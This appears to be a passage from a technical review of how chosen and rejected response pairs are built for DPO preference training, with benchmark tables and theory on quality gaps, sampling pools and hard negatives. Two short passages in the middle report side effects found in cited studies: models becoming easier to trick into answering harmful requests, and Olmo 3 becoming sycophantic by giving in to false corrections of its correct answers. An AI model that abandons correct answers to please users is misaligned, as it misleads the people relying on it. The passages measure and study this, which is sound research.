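| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 34.3 | 28.8 | 39.2 | 27.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 45.8 | 44.2 | 66.2 | 41.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 57.5 | 64.0 | 77.7 | 63.1 |
| Tülu-3-8B-SFT, before DPO | 57.2 | 71.3 | 76.0 | 31.2 |
| After DPO on 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 72.5 | 79.8 | 39.9 |
| After DPO on 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 78.6 | 83.4 | 42.6 |
| After DPO on the original Tülu 3 data | 63.0 | 80.4 | 84.2 | 42.6 |

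The pairs from two small models worked as well as the original data, and generating them took about 6% as much computation. GPT-4o rated the chosen responses at 3.98 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.44 in the original data.

However, the Qwen models are "weak" only on average. Both the 1.5B and the 3B model were much better than Tülu-3-8B-SFT on MATH, so the gain there may be ordinary learning from a better teacher. The IFEval result is stronger evidence for the hypothesis, because the trained model reached 78.6 although the model that wrote its chosen responses scored only 64.0. The GSM8K result for the smallest pair is similar, with the score rising from 76.0 to 79.8 although the better teacher scored only 66.2.

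The recipe also worked on another starting model, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, which rose from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 for its own original preference data.

In some of these pairs, the rejected response is nearly correct. In one, a girl brings 30 cupcakes for a class of 27 students, a teacher and an aide, and three students are absent. The 3B model correctly finds that 4 cupcakes are left. The 1.5B model follows the same steps but forgets the two adults and answers 6. In other pairs, the chosen response has more detail, or explains an answer that the rejected response only states. Very weak models also sometimes fail in an obvious way, by repeating themselves until they hit the length limit.

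### How wide the gap has to be

To find out how much the gap matters, Geng and colleagues built a preference dataset from each of the 21 possible pairs of the seven Qwen 2.5 models, which range from 0.5B to 72B parameters. The larger model's answers were always the chosen ones. They trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on each dataset. GPT-4o scored 10,000 responses from every model on a scale of 1 to 5, and the gap is the difference between two models' average scores. Because the gap is an average, individual response pairs in a dataset can have much wider, narrower or even reversed gaps.

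Benchmark scores rose with the gap up to about 0.55 points and then stayed flat. The original Tülu 3 data fell on the same curve. This suggests that a developer should avoid pairing two models that are almost equally good, but gains nothing by choosing an extremely weak model as the weaker one.

One dataset, whose chosen responses came from the 1.5B model, did worse than its gap predicted. Geng and colleagues suggest that this model was too weak compared with the one being trained. Once the chosen responses came from a model about as good as the one being trained, using a still stronger model added little. However, Pan and colleagues found that the quality of the chosen response mattered more than the gap.

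Training on two datasets made the model worse than it was before. Both datasets used chosen responses from the 72B model, with rejected responses from the 32B model in one and the 14B model in the other. During training, the probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected responses fell, as in likelihood displacement. Geng and colleagues conjecture that this is especially harmful when both responses are much better than the trained model's own, because training then suppresses good behavior. They did not test this explanation. It also doesn't explain why pairing responses from the 32B and 14B models did not push the trained model below its starting score, since both of those models were stronger than it too.

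### Model size as a label

The recipe assumes that the larger model's answer is better, which is sometimes false. When GPT-4o relabeled the pairs from the 3B and 1.5B models, it preferred the 3B model's answer 80.5% of the time. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average score of 62.9, slightly below the 63.4 from labeling by size alone, so paying for a judge did not help here.

Agreement with a judge doesn't prove that a label is right. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) compares labels that prefer the larger model's answer with known correct answers. Only 17.6% to 23.6% of the pairs could be checked this way, because in most of the others both answers were wrong. In the pairs that could be checked, the larger model's answer was correct 84.5% to 89.1% of the time on agentic tasks, which take several actions, but only about 66% of the time on reasoning tasks. Training Qwen3-8B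 to prefer answers from the 7B version of the search model ZeroSearch over those from the 3B version also lowered its score on multi-step questions by 1.3 points, even though the two teachers belong to the same family.

Across families, size is a poor guide. Gemma2-2B, for example, clearly outperforms Qwen1.5-4B, which has twice as many parameters.

### Why two poor teachers can help a better student

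Geng and colleagues prove a version of their hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple classifier that answers yes or no. Each classifier is a direction in space, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between its direction and the true one. At 36 degrees it is 80% accurate, at 54 degrees 70% and at 72 degrees 60%. For every input, the better teacher's answer is the chosen response and the worse teacher's is the rejected one. If the teachers agree, the two pushes cancel and the student learns nothing from that input. Averaged over all inputs, training moves the student along

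direction of the better teacher − direction of the worse teacher

Suppose that the true direction is east on a flat map, and that the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate. If each teacher is an arrow of length 1, the better teacher's arrow reaches 0.59 to the east and the worse teacher's reaches 0.31. The useful signal in their difference is therefore always a push of 0.28 to the east, even if the student is more accurate than both teachers.

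The teachers also point partly north or south, and the difference between these errors is the spurious signal. The table shows the effect of moving an 80% accurate student, whose own error is to the north, by 0.2 times the difference.

| Better teacher errs to the | Worse teacher errs to the | Push east | Push north | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | North | 0.28 | −0.14 | 81.7% |
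| South | South | 0.28 | 0.14 | 80.3% |
| South | North | 0.28 | −1.76 | 91.5% |
| North | South | 0.28 | 1.76 | 73.7% |

The student gets worse only in the last row, where the spurious push adds to its existing error. This happens easily on a map, because there are only two ways to be wrong. In a space with thousands of dimensions, errors can point in so many directions that two unrelated ones are almost always nearly at right angles. The spurious push then moves the student in a new direction instead of adding to its old error, which does little harm at first. For a student and teachers with these accuracies, the theorem guarantees that at least 90% of randomly drawn teacher pairs help once there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

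Training also has to stop in time. If the student in the third row is trained for five times as long, it turns past east and its accuracy falls to 73.8%.

The random drawing is the weak point of the analogy because language models learn from overlapping text, so a teacher's mistakes may well resemble the student's. The theorem also uses a simpler loss than DPO, with no sigmoid and no reference model.

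### How later open models used the recipe

The most prominent models trained this way are the Allen Institute for AI's open models, described in *Olmo 3* (2025). Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen responses and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected ones. According to Interconnects' blog post on the release, also titled *Olmo 3*, Hugging Face had used a very similar method for SmolLM3.

This version still emphasizes the difference between the paired responses, but its teacher is stronger than the model being trained. On ten benchmarks for reasoning models, Qwen3 32B averaged 83.2, the 7B model being trained 70.3 and Qwen3 0.6B 35.1. Even so, SFT on the stronger model's answers lowered the trained model's average to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. The developers suspect that the model had already learned from better reasoning examples, so it had nothing more to gain from imitating these answers.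 DPO lowered the IFEval score from 79.7 to 75.2, but its overall benefit lasted through the next stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. In single runs, the model averaged 74.1 after that stage with prior DPO, compared with 71.9 without it.

For the version of Olmo 3 that answers without long reasoning, the developers compared several sources of pairs on nine benchmarks.

| Preference data | Average |
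|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 51.9 |
| Pool of mostly strong models, ranked by GPT-4.1 | 55.4 |
| The same, with weak models always in the pool | 56.3 |
| The same, with the worst answer as the rejected one | 57.4 |
| Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B | 57.6 |
| The two previous sources combined | 60.4 |

The unmodified pool did no better than the preference data from the previous generation of Olmo, which reached 55.5. The developers think the models in the pool were all so good that their answers hardly differed in quality, and adding bad answers helped. Combining judged pairs with pairs labeled by model size worked best, but about two thirds of the last 2.8-point gain came from one benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, where the score rose from 49.5 to 66.9.

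More pairs did not always help. Scores on AlpacaEval and a set of logic puzzles peaked at roughly 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while scores on a mathematics contest were still rising. The developers therefore treated the amount of data as a setting to tune, which fits the theorem's implication that training should stop in time.

In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the hypothesis on mathematical reasoning. They trained Nemotron-8B to prefer solutions by s1-7B to those by s1-3B, without checking any answers. This worked about as well as training on pairs of verified correct and incorrect solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. They then kept s1-3B as the source of rejected solutions and used increasingly strong models for the chosen ones. The average gap in how well each step followed from the last grew from 0.96 to 2.08 on a five-point scale. Mathematics scores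 barely moved, but scores in science and programming kept rising, so the point where a wider gap stops helping may depend on the task.

When Lee and colleagues paired solutions from a single model and marked the incorrect one as chosen, Nemotron-8B's mathematics score still rose slightly. They conclude that much of what the model learns concerns the reasoning process and not the final answer. Some of the gain may also come from DPO training in general, whichever solution is marked as better.

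### Everything else that separates the two models

If one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one, the label also identifies the writer. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, express this in a formula. Let p_c be the share of the chosen model's responses with some feature, such as bullet points, and p_r the share of the rejected model's. Someone who looks only at that feature can guess the label with accuracy

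½ + ½ |p_c − p_r|

If a feature appears in 70% of chosen responses and 20% of rejected ones, a classifier can use that feature alone to tell them apart with 75% accuracy, and collecting more pairs doesn't reduce this figure. In one dataset, a classifier given only the formatting marks in answers to mathematics problems told chosen and rejected responses apart perfectly.

Curci and colleagues took a judged dataset with responses from many models and replaced them with responses from single pairs of models, without a judge. OLMo2-1B-SFT had gained 4.80 points from training on the original data, but it lost 0.14 on average with the single-pair data. During training, models learned to order the single-pair responses much more accurately than the judged ones, yet their benchmark scores improved less, which suggests that they were learning to recognise which model wrote each response. Using responses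 from nine models instead of two, still without a judge, gave better results for three of the four trained models, but the results remained well below those from the judged data. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' Stronger Preferred pairs, which had also lowered scores, share this weakness.

It is not clear why Geng and colleagues had so much more success, but length may be part of the reason. Qwen3-4B's answers were longer than Qwen3-0.6B's in 82% of pairs, whereas the chosen responses in Geng and colleagues' best dataset were slightly shorter on average. But Curci and colleagues also got poor results from OLMo 2 pairs with almost no difference in length. Geng and colleagues searched harder for good settings and reported the best of five random seeds, as the Tülu 3 developers had done. A developer who wants to use the recipe should at least limit differences in length, as the Olmo 3 team did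 for conversations, and compare the results with those from a smaller set of judged pairs.

The stronger model can also be worse in ways that ability benchmarks don't measure. Qwen 2.5 3B is easier to trick into answering harmful requests than the 1.5B model. After training on responses from that pair, Tülu-3-8B-SFT's score for resisting such tricks fell from 90.1 to 74.7. Training on the original Tülu 3 data also lowered the score, to 79.1, so the prompts may account for much of the fall.

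*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in Olmo 3. The researchers asked models factual questions, told them that their correct answers were wrong, and counted how often they gave in. The 7B model gave in 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards. Qwen3 32B gives in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B. Training only on the pairs labeled by model size produced a rate of 35%, and reversing the labels lowered it to 0.6%. Across 15 models trained on different pairs of teachers, the logarithm of the ratio between the teachers' rates explained about three quarters of the variation in how often the trained models gave in.

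As with the bold sections, the models learned from a difference, but nobody could have seen this one by reading the pairs. Only 4% of the data was multi-turn conversations, and Blank and colleagues found no case of a model giving in to a false correction. Removing up to 60,000 suspicious pairs hardly helped. Comparing the two teachers on such traits before generating any data is a more promising check.

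## Choosing the two responses from a pool of samples

A developer can avoid rewarding one model's habits over another's by drawing both responses from the model being trained. The model answers each prompt several times, a reward model or judge scores the answers, and the developer uses the highest-scoring answer as the chosen response and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. If five answers score 7.1, 6.4, 6.0, 5.8 and 3.9, the developer pairs the 7.1 answer with the 3.9 answer.

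Developers commonly sample five responses per prompt. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that a larger pool did not work better for three of the four models they trained, even though the best of 200 responses should be better than the best of five.

### How the gap grows with the number of samples

A model's answers to one prompt often get scores that roughly follow a normal distribution, with some mean µ and standard deviation σ. The expected distance between the best and worst of n such scores is

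σ · ∫ [ 1 − Φ(z)ⁿ − (1 − Φ(z))ⁿ ] dz

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and the integral runs over all z. A point z lies between the worst and best scores unless all n scores fall below it, which has probability Φ(z)ⁿ, or all n fall above it. Adding up the remaining probability along the whole line gives the expected length of the gap.

| Samples per prompt | Best score, in σ above the mean | Best minus worst, in σ |
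|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| 60 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 200 | 2.7 | 5.5 |
| 400 | 3.0 | 5.9 |

Drawing forty times as many samples makes the quality gap between the chosen and rejected responses only 2.4 times as wide. Half of that growth comes from better chosen responses and half from worse rejected ones.

### Twenty-one ways to pair the same samples

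Xiao and colleagues took prompts from UltraFeedback and scored the answers with the ArmoRM reward model. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct, and SFT-only versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs made from the best and worst of five samples raised its length-controlled win rate from 23.8% to 45.2%. The win rate reached 46.9% with 20 samples, but was only 43.0% with 60, 43.1% with 200 and 42.0% with 400.

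These runs don't show whether the chosen or the rejected response causes the harm. To find out, Xiao and colleagues picked seven responses from each pool of 200: the best, the worst, and those with scores closest to µ − 2σ, µ − σ, µ, µ + σ and µ + 2σ. They trained a separate copy of each model on each of the 21 possible pairings. The table gives length-controlled win rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

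| Rejected (down), chosen (across) | µ − 2σ | µ − σ | µ | µ + σ | µ + 2σ | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Worst** | 25.4 | 32.2 | 37.7 | 39.2 | 42.6 | 43.1 |
| **µ − 2σ** | | 29.6 | 38.8 | 44.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| **µ − σ** | | | 31.3 | 43.7 | 47.7 | 47.8 |
| **µ** | | | | 36.0 | 47.8 | 47.7 |
| **µ + σ** | | | | | 34.6 | 38.1 |
| **µ + 2σ** | | | | | | 25.9 |

Each column keeps the chosen response fixed. When the chosen response is the best of the 200, any rejected response from µ − 2σ up to the average gives a win rate of about 48. Using the worst response as the rejected one lowers the win rate by five points. A rejected response at µ + 2σ is nearly as good as the chosen one, and training on such pairs barely improves the model.

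Each row keeps the rejected response fixed. With the rejected response at µ − 2σ, the win rate rises from 29.6 to 48.2 as the chosen response improves from µ − σ to µ + 2σ. Using the best of the 200 as the chosen response does not raise the win rate further.

Moving along a row also widens the gap, so testing whether the gain comes from the better chosen response requires comparing results along the diagonals, where the nominal gap is constant. At a gap of 2σ, the win rate rises from 38.8 to 43.7 to 47.8 as both responses get better. With the chosen response fixed at µ + 2σ, widening the gap from σ to 2σ adds 13 points, and widening it from 2σ to 4σ adds only 0.4. For this model, widening the gap helps a lot up to about 2σ and very little after that, while better chosen responses keep helping for longer.

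The other three models broadly agree. This table shows what happens when the chosen response is always the best of the 200.

| Rejected response | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B after SFT | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Mistral-7B after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 43.1 | 16.8 | 33.5 | 15.9 |
| µ − 2σ | 48.1 | 19.1 | 34.2 | 19.6 |
| µ − σ | 47.8 | 18.6 | 31.7 | 17.3 |
| µ | 47.7 | 17.8 | 28.9 | 17.3 |
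| µ + σ | 38.1 | 17.6 | 23.3 | 16.1 |
| µ + 2σ | 25.9 | 10.6 | 19.8 | 8.0 |
| No preference training | 23.8 | 7.5 | 17.6 | 6.9 |

All four models did best with a rejected response at µ − 2σ. Mistral-7B-Instruct depended most on a wide gap. Its score dropped by over five points when the rejected response was average, but by less than one point when the rejected response was the worst one. Xiao and colleagues trained this model with a β of 0.1 instead of 0.01, which may be part of the reason. Pan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a randomly picked rejected response did about as well as the worst one. That finding fits the two Llama columns better than the Mistral-7B-Instruct column.

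### Why the worst response is a poor choice

On paper, the widest gap should be best, at least at first. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, calculated how much a single DPO update improves the average quality of a model's answers. Let q_w and q_l be the quality scores of the two responses. Judging from this one pair, the direction that raises average quality fastest is q_w g_w + q_l g_l, where g_w and g_l are again the gradients of the two log-probabilities, while DPO moves the model along g_w − g_l. If both gradients have squared length C and their inner product is s, the overlap between the two directions is

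(C − s) · (q_w − q_l)

Jin and colleagues set s to zero because, they argue, gradients for separate answers are nearly perpendicular in large models. The improvement is then proportional to the quality gap. Keeping s in the formula shows that a pair with similar gradients improves the model less for the same quality gap. However, the estimate from a single pair is noisy, and the calculation describes only the start of training.

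Xiao and colleagues explain the harm by arguing that extreme pairs saturate the loss, leaving little to learn from them. They put the reward model's scores inside the sigmoid, but DPO's loss uses implicit rewards, which start at zero for every pair. ArmoRM's scores also vary very little. For the two prompts they plot, σ is 0.004 and 0.010, so even a gap of 5.5σ would hardly change the sigmoid's output. Their training curves are better evidence. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached its lowest loss on the pairs of best and worst responses without becoming the best model, so it may have learned to recognise the worst responses by features that have little to do with ordinary quality.

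If the scores were exactly normal, the worst of 200 responses would lie only about 0.7σ below the one at µ − 2σ. A five-point drop over such a short distance suggests that the worst responses are often broken, such as answers that cut off or repeat themselves. Xiao and colleagues also tried rejected responses near µ − 3σ and µ − 4σ, with results close to those for the worst response (44.1 and 43.6), but these add little because the response closest to either point in a pool of 200 will usually be the worst one. The experiment also did not control for similarity. A broken answer probably shares less wording with a good answer than an ordinary weak one does, so dissimilarity could be causing part of the drop. A developer can look into this by reading a few dozen of the worst responses before training on them.

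The final recipe uses the best of all n samples as the chosen response and the worst of only five as the rejected response. Xiao and colleagues present the worst of five as a substitute for µ − 2σ, though on average it lies at about µ − 1.2σ. Win rates rose for all four models as n grew from 5 to 200, apart from a slight drop for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after 100. The pattern was similar with a second reward model.

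Drawing more samples gives a modest improvement. With 400 samples, pairing the best response with one at µ − 2σ gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a win rate of 49.1, compared with 45.2 for pairing the best and worst of five. The paper that introduced SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, had reported 48.2 for ordinary DPO on the same model with five samples, so the true gain may be smaller. On GSM8K and three other question-answering tests, the models trained with 200 samples did about as well as those trained with five.

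### What DPO would converge to

Pan and colleagues approached the same problem from theory. Let p_w(y|x) be how often response y appears among the chosen responses to a prompt, and p_l(y|x) how often it appears among the rejected ones. If the dataset draws the two sides independently, the model that minimises the DPO loss is

π(y|x) ∝ ( p_w(y|x) / p_l(y|x) )^(1/β) · π_ref(y|x)

To see why, take any two responses a and b. Pairs where a is chosen and b is rejected occur in proportion to p_w(a) · p_l(b), and the reverse pairs in proportion to p_w(b) · p_l(a). The loss is lowest when the model's predicted preferences match these frequencies. That happens when the implicit reward of each response equals log(p_w/p_l) plus a constant, and solving for π gives the formula. This derivation doesn't require the people or judges who made the labels to follow the Bradley–Terry model. The independence assumption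 is reasonable for two separate samples but fails for edited pairs, where the rejected response is nearly a copy of the chosen one.

To see what the formula implies, suppose a model's answers to a prompt fall into four kinds and β is 1.

| | Excellent | Ordinary | Poor | Dreadful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 10% | 60% | 20% | 10% |
| Chosen responses | 40% | 55% | 4% | 1% |
| Rejected responses | 5% | 55% | 30% | 10% |
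| **Result of training** | 55.7% | 41.8% | 1.9% | 0.7% |
| Result if the rejected responses are 10% poor and 30% dreadful | 53.9% | 40.4% | 5.4% | 0.2% |
| Result if the chosen responses are 60% excellent and 35% ordinary | 74.1% | 23.6% | 1.6% | 0.6% |

Replacing poor rejected responses with much worse ones slightly harms the result. The effect is small because the chosen responses rarely include either kind, and it is negative because the data then contain less evidence against answers that are merely poor. Improving the chosen responses makes a much larger difference. Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the chosen responses matters most, and that widening the quality gap helps mainly when it brings in better chosen responses.

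They also argue that a model is unlikely to end up much better than the chosen responses it trains on, but their formula doesn't impose that limit. In the example, 40% of the chosen responses are excellent, compared with 55.7% of the trained model's answers. With β at 0.1, as in many real runs, the formula raises each ratio to the tenth power, and almost every answer becomes excellent in all three versions of the example. At that setting, the theory no longer explains why one dataset should beat another. The difference must come from how far training gets before it stops and how the model generalises.

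A second theorem, that training does not change the probability of a response absent from the data, also leaves out generalisation. It would be true if a model stored a separate number for every response, but in a real network responses share parameters. That is how training on No and Never could make Yes more likely, and how training on pairs with two and three bold sections could lead to answers with 81.

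A third result applies when the chosen responses stay fixed but the model keeps generating new rejected ones as it trains. The gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over a model's own samples, because the probabilities always sum to one. The push against the rejected responses therefore roughly cancels out, and what remains is SFT on the chosen responses with a weak pull towards the reference model. On UltraFeedback, this form of DPO had a length-controlled win rate of 37.6, similar to 35.8 for plain SFT.

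### Better chosen responses or a wider gap

For their main experiments, Pan and colleagues collected responses from several sources for 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, scored them with a reward model, and labeled five per prompt as best, high, medium, low and worst. One series of runs always used the best response as the chosen one and varied the rejected one. The other always used the worst response as the rejected one and varied the chosen one. The fifth column below averages four other tests: GSM8K, MMLU, IFEval and TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model avoids common misconceptions.

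| Chosen / rejected | Average score of chosen | Average gap | AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | Average of four other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best / worst | −0.9 | 7.6 | 36.5 | 71.2 |
| Best / low | −0.9 | 4.0 | 34.5 | 69.9 |
| Best / medium | −0.9 | 3.3 | 34.2 | 69.9 |
| Best / high | −0.9 | 2.3 | 33.6 | 69.1 |
| High / worst | −3.2 | 5.3 | 30.9 | 70.4 |
| Medium / worst | −4.2 | 4.4 | 26.7 | 68.6 |
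| Low / worst | −4.9 | 3.6 | 25.8 | 68.3 |
| No preference training | | | 12.7 | 65.0 |

On AlpacaEval 2, the quality of the chosen response matters more than the quality of the rejected one. Raising the chosen response from low to best adds 10.7 points to the win rate, while lowering the rejected response from high to worst adds 2.9. The best/low and low/worst pairs have similar quality gaps, but their win rates differ by almost nine points.

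On the other four tests, lowering the rejected response from high to worst adds 2.1 points, close to the 2.9 from improving the chosen response. High/worst beats best/low, although its chosen responses are worse. SFT on the best responses alone averages 68.1, about three points less than DPO with the best and worst responses. The model therefore learned something useful from the rejected responses, but AlpacaEval 2 scores barely reflect it.

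On Open Assistant 2, a smaller set of 4,603 prompts, making the rejected response worse had no consistent effect, but better chosen responses again raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate, from 15.2 to 20.9. All of these runs lowered the IFEval score, and the largest drop, from 74.3 to 66.5, occurred with the weakest chosen responses.

To separate the two effects more clearly, Pan and colleagues built four more datasets that combined large or small gaps with better or worse chosen responses. They then swapped rejected responses between the datasets.

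| Dataset | Average score of chosen | Average gap | AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large gap, better chosen | −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 |
| The same chosen responses, smaller gap | −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6 |
| Small gap, better chosen | −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4 |
| The same chosen responses, larger gap | −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2 |
| Large gap, worse chosen | −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3 |
| Small gap, worse chosen | −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3 |

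As described earlier, the results for the large-gap datasets were 8.7 points for better chosen responses and 1.4 points for a wider gap alone. For the small-gap datasets, they were 7.1 and 0.8 points.

In another of the paper's comparisons, a large gap gives a gain of 4.6 points over a small one. The comparison is meant to hold chosen quality constant, but the chosen responses in the large-gap dataset were slightly better, at −2.98 against −3.56. The swapped datasets make it possible to separate the two effects. The pairs that produced the scores of 31.6 and 28.4 have identical rejected responses, so 3.2 of the 4.6 points came from changing the chosen responses and the other 1.4 from changing the rejected ones. The paper's other estimate of the gap's effect, 3.0 points among the worse datasets, has the same problem to a greater degree, because the average chosen score there moves from −5.15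 to −6.59.

None of these gaps was close to zero. Under the Bradley–Terry model, even a gap of 1.34 means the chosen response has a 79% chance of being better. Xiao and colleagues found that the gap mattered most when the two responses were nearly equal in quality, but the average gaps in Pan and colleagues' datasets are largely outside that range.

### Two studies of the same starting model

Geng and colleagues started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT and paired responses from weak models with responses from weaker ones. They found that better chosen responses added little once the chosen responses came from a model about as good as the one being trained. Pan and colleagues started from the same model but found that better chosen responses kept helping throughout the range they tested.

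Part of the disagreement comes from the benchmarks. Geng and colleagues averaged 11 of them, so no single test could dominate, whereas the headline figures from Pan and colleagues come from AlpacaEval 2. On their other tests, higher-quality chosen responses give a much smaller advantage. AlpacaEval 2's judge and the reward model that sorted the responses may also reward similar qualities, which would make selection by that reward model look especially effective.

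The studies also varied quality in different ways. Geng and colleagues changed the model that wrote the chosen responses, using models with up to 72 billion parameters, so their better datasets also came from different models. Pan and colleagues picked better or worse responses to the same prompt from a mixed pool. Many of the weaker responses in that pool may have been worse than what Tülu-3-8B-SFT could write itself, and Geng and colleagues also suspected that quality mattered below that level. The reward model's average score for Tülu-3-8B-SFT's own answers would show whether the weaker responses were worse, but Pan and colleagues don't report it.

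Xiao and colleagues' grid offers a partial check, because µ is by definition the average quality of the model's own answers. With the gap held at 2σ, raising the chosen response from µ to µ + 2σ added nine points on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, about four for each of the two SFT-only models, and two for Mistral-7B-Instruct. So raising the chosen response above the model's average quality can help, at least on this benchmark. These better responses were unusually good samples from the model itself, which may be easier to learn from than a much stronger model's answers.

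### How developers built pairs in 2026

Pools are often small in practice. Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4*, drew four samples per prompt. The expected gap for a pool of four is about 2σ, close to where the curve flattened for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They filtered helpfulness pairs by score, gap (at least 2 points) and length, as described earlier. For safety prompts, which the judge scored out of 5, they required the chosen response to score above 3 and at least 1 point higher than the rejected one. When several responses tied for worst, they kept up to two of them as separate rejected responses.

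They built a separate dataset for each of their two models, with 154,561 and 144,131 pairs. One set of mathematics prompts supplied 5,000 pairs for the smaller model when it reasoned briefly, but only 874 when it reasoned at length. Longer reasoning probably made the four answers more uniformly correct, so fewer prompts produced a two-point difference. If so, a developer whose model is already good at a task will need larger pools or harder prompts to find usable pairs.

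*Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) sets stricter conditions for a model that answers questions about images. Other models first write a checklist of essential and additional points for each question, and give each point a weight from 1 to 3. The model being trained then answers the question 32 times, and a judge gives each answer no credit, half credit or full credit on every point. A chosen response must get full credit on every essential point, except that it may get half credit on one. A rejected response must get no credit on at least one essential point or half credit on at least two. The weighted totals of the two responses must also differ by at least 5. Yu and colleagues keep the four qualifying pairs with the widest gaps, using no response more than twice.

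They tested these rules on their own benchmark, where the full method scored 61.0.

| Change to the rules | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 61.0 |
| Random qualifying pairs instead of the widest gaps | 60.8 |
| Narrowest qualifying gaps | 60.0 |
| No limit on reusing a response | 59.3 |
| No requirements on essential points | 58.4 |

Once the minimum gap was in place, picking the pairs with the widest gaps worked almost the same as picking at random. Removing the requirements on essential points hurt performance the most. That change removed both the minimum standard for the chosen response and the definite flaw in the rejected one, so the result doesn't show which matters more. Yu and colleagues also compared their checklist rules with filtering by outcome, such as whether the final answer is correct, on three public tests. Filtering by outcome lowered the average from 81.1 to 75.8, while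 the checklist rules raised it to 82.7. A response can misread a chart and still reach the correct answer, and outcome filtering would count that response as good.

A response with a high score can still work poorly as the chosen response. Jin and colleagues trained LLaMA2-7B to write like particular people and measured quality by word overlap with what each person had really written, so the real text gets a perfect score. Yet training with the real text as the chosen response and a sampled response as the rejected one lowered the overlap on three of four tasks, including from 0.37 to 0.25 for abstracts of scientific papers. Taking both responses from ten of the model's own samples and choosing the pair with the widest gap in overlap raised it to 0.45. Giving extra weight to pairs that the model ranked wrongly or with low confidence added almost nothing on that task and at most 0.013 on the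 others. Jin and colleagues used the same measure to select the pairs and evaluate the results, which probably makes the method look better than it is.

Sometimes a very bad response is the right one to reject, when the model actually produces such responses and the developer wants it to stop. In *DharmaOCR*, Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained models to transcribe scanned pages, a task in which a model occasionally repeats the same words until it reaches the length limit. For each page, they collected the outputs of four models and a reference transcription, and had a judge score all five. They kept about a fifth of all possible pairs, of which there were ten per page, and used looping outputs as rejected responses wherever they could. On 496 test pages, DPO reduced the number of loops from 80 to 20 for a model based on Gemma 3 and from 8 to 1 for one based on Nanonets-OCR2,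 and slightly improved the transcriptions of both. They did not train a version without the looping examples, so some of the reduction may come from DPO on the other pairs.

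## Hard negatives in representation learning and what carries over

Researchers who favor near misses as rejected responses often borrow the argument from an older field, contrastive representation learning. In that field, a network learns to turn items such as photos or sentences into embeddings, giving similar embeddings to items that belong together. Each training example has an anchor, a match (the "positive") and one or more non-matches ("negatives"). A hard negative is a non-match that the network still places close to the anchor. Hard negatives often speed up learning, but the hardest can ruin it.

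### How the loss favors close non-matches

Many contrastive methods use the InfoNCE loss. Write s₊ for the similarity between the anchor and its match, and s_k for the similarity between the anchor and non-match k. With a temperature τ, the loss is

loss = −log [ exp(s₊/τ) / ( exp(s₊/τ) + Σ exp(s_k/τ) ) ]

The fraction is the probability of picking the match out of the list. Wang and Liu (2020), in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*, worked out how strongly the loss pushes on each similarity. The push against non-match k is P_k/τ, where P_k is the probability of picking that non-match instead. The pull on the match equals all these pushes added together. Each non-match's share of the total push is therefore

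exp(s_k/τ) / Σ exp(s_j/τ), where the sum covers the non-matches only

In an invented example, the anchor is the search query "How long should I soft-boil an egg?" and the temperature is 0.2.

| Passage | Similarity to the query | exp(s/τ) | Push or pull | Share of the push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match: "Six minutes gives a firm white and a runny yolk." | 0.9 | 90.0 | 2.16 (pull) | |
| "For a hard-boiled egg, allow ten minutes." | 0.8 | 54.6 | 1.72 | 80% |
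| "Poach eggs in water that barely simmers." | 0.5 | 12.2 | 0.38 | 18% |
| "The museum closes at six on Sundays." | 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.05 | 2% |

The passage about hard-boiled eggs gets 80% of the push, although nobody marked it as important. At a temperature of 0.07, it would get 99%. Wang and Liu warn that an extremely low temperature limits training to the nearest one or two non-matches and makes the embeddings much worse. A simpler loss that pushes every non-match equally did much worse than InfoNCE, but it became competitive when they applied it only to the closest non-matches. Emphasizing hard negatives therefore seems to matter more than the exact formula.

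With a single non-match, InfoNCE becomes −log sigmoid((s₊ − s₋)/τ). This is the Bradley–Terry loss used for reward models and DPO, with similarity to the anchor in place of the response's score. The prompt corresponds to the anchor, so a hard negative corresponds to a rejected response that the model scores highly for that prompt, whether or not it resembles the chosen response.

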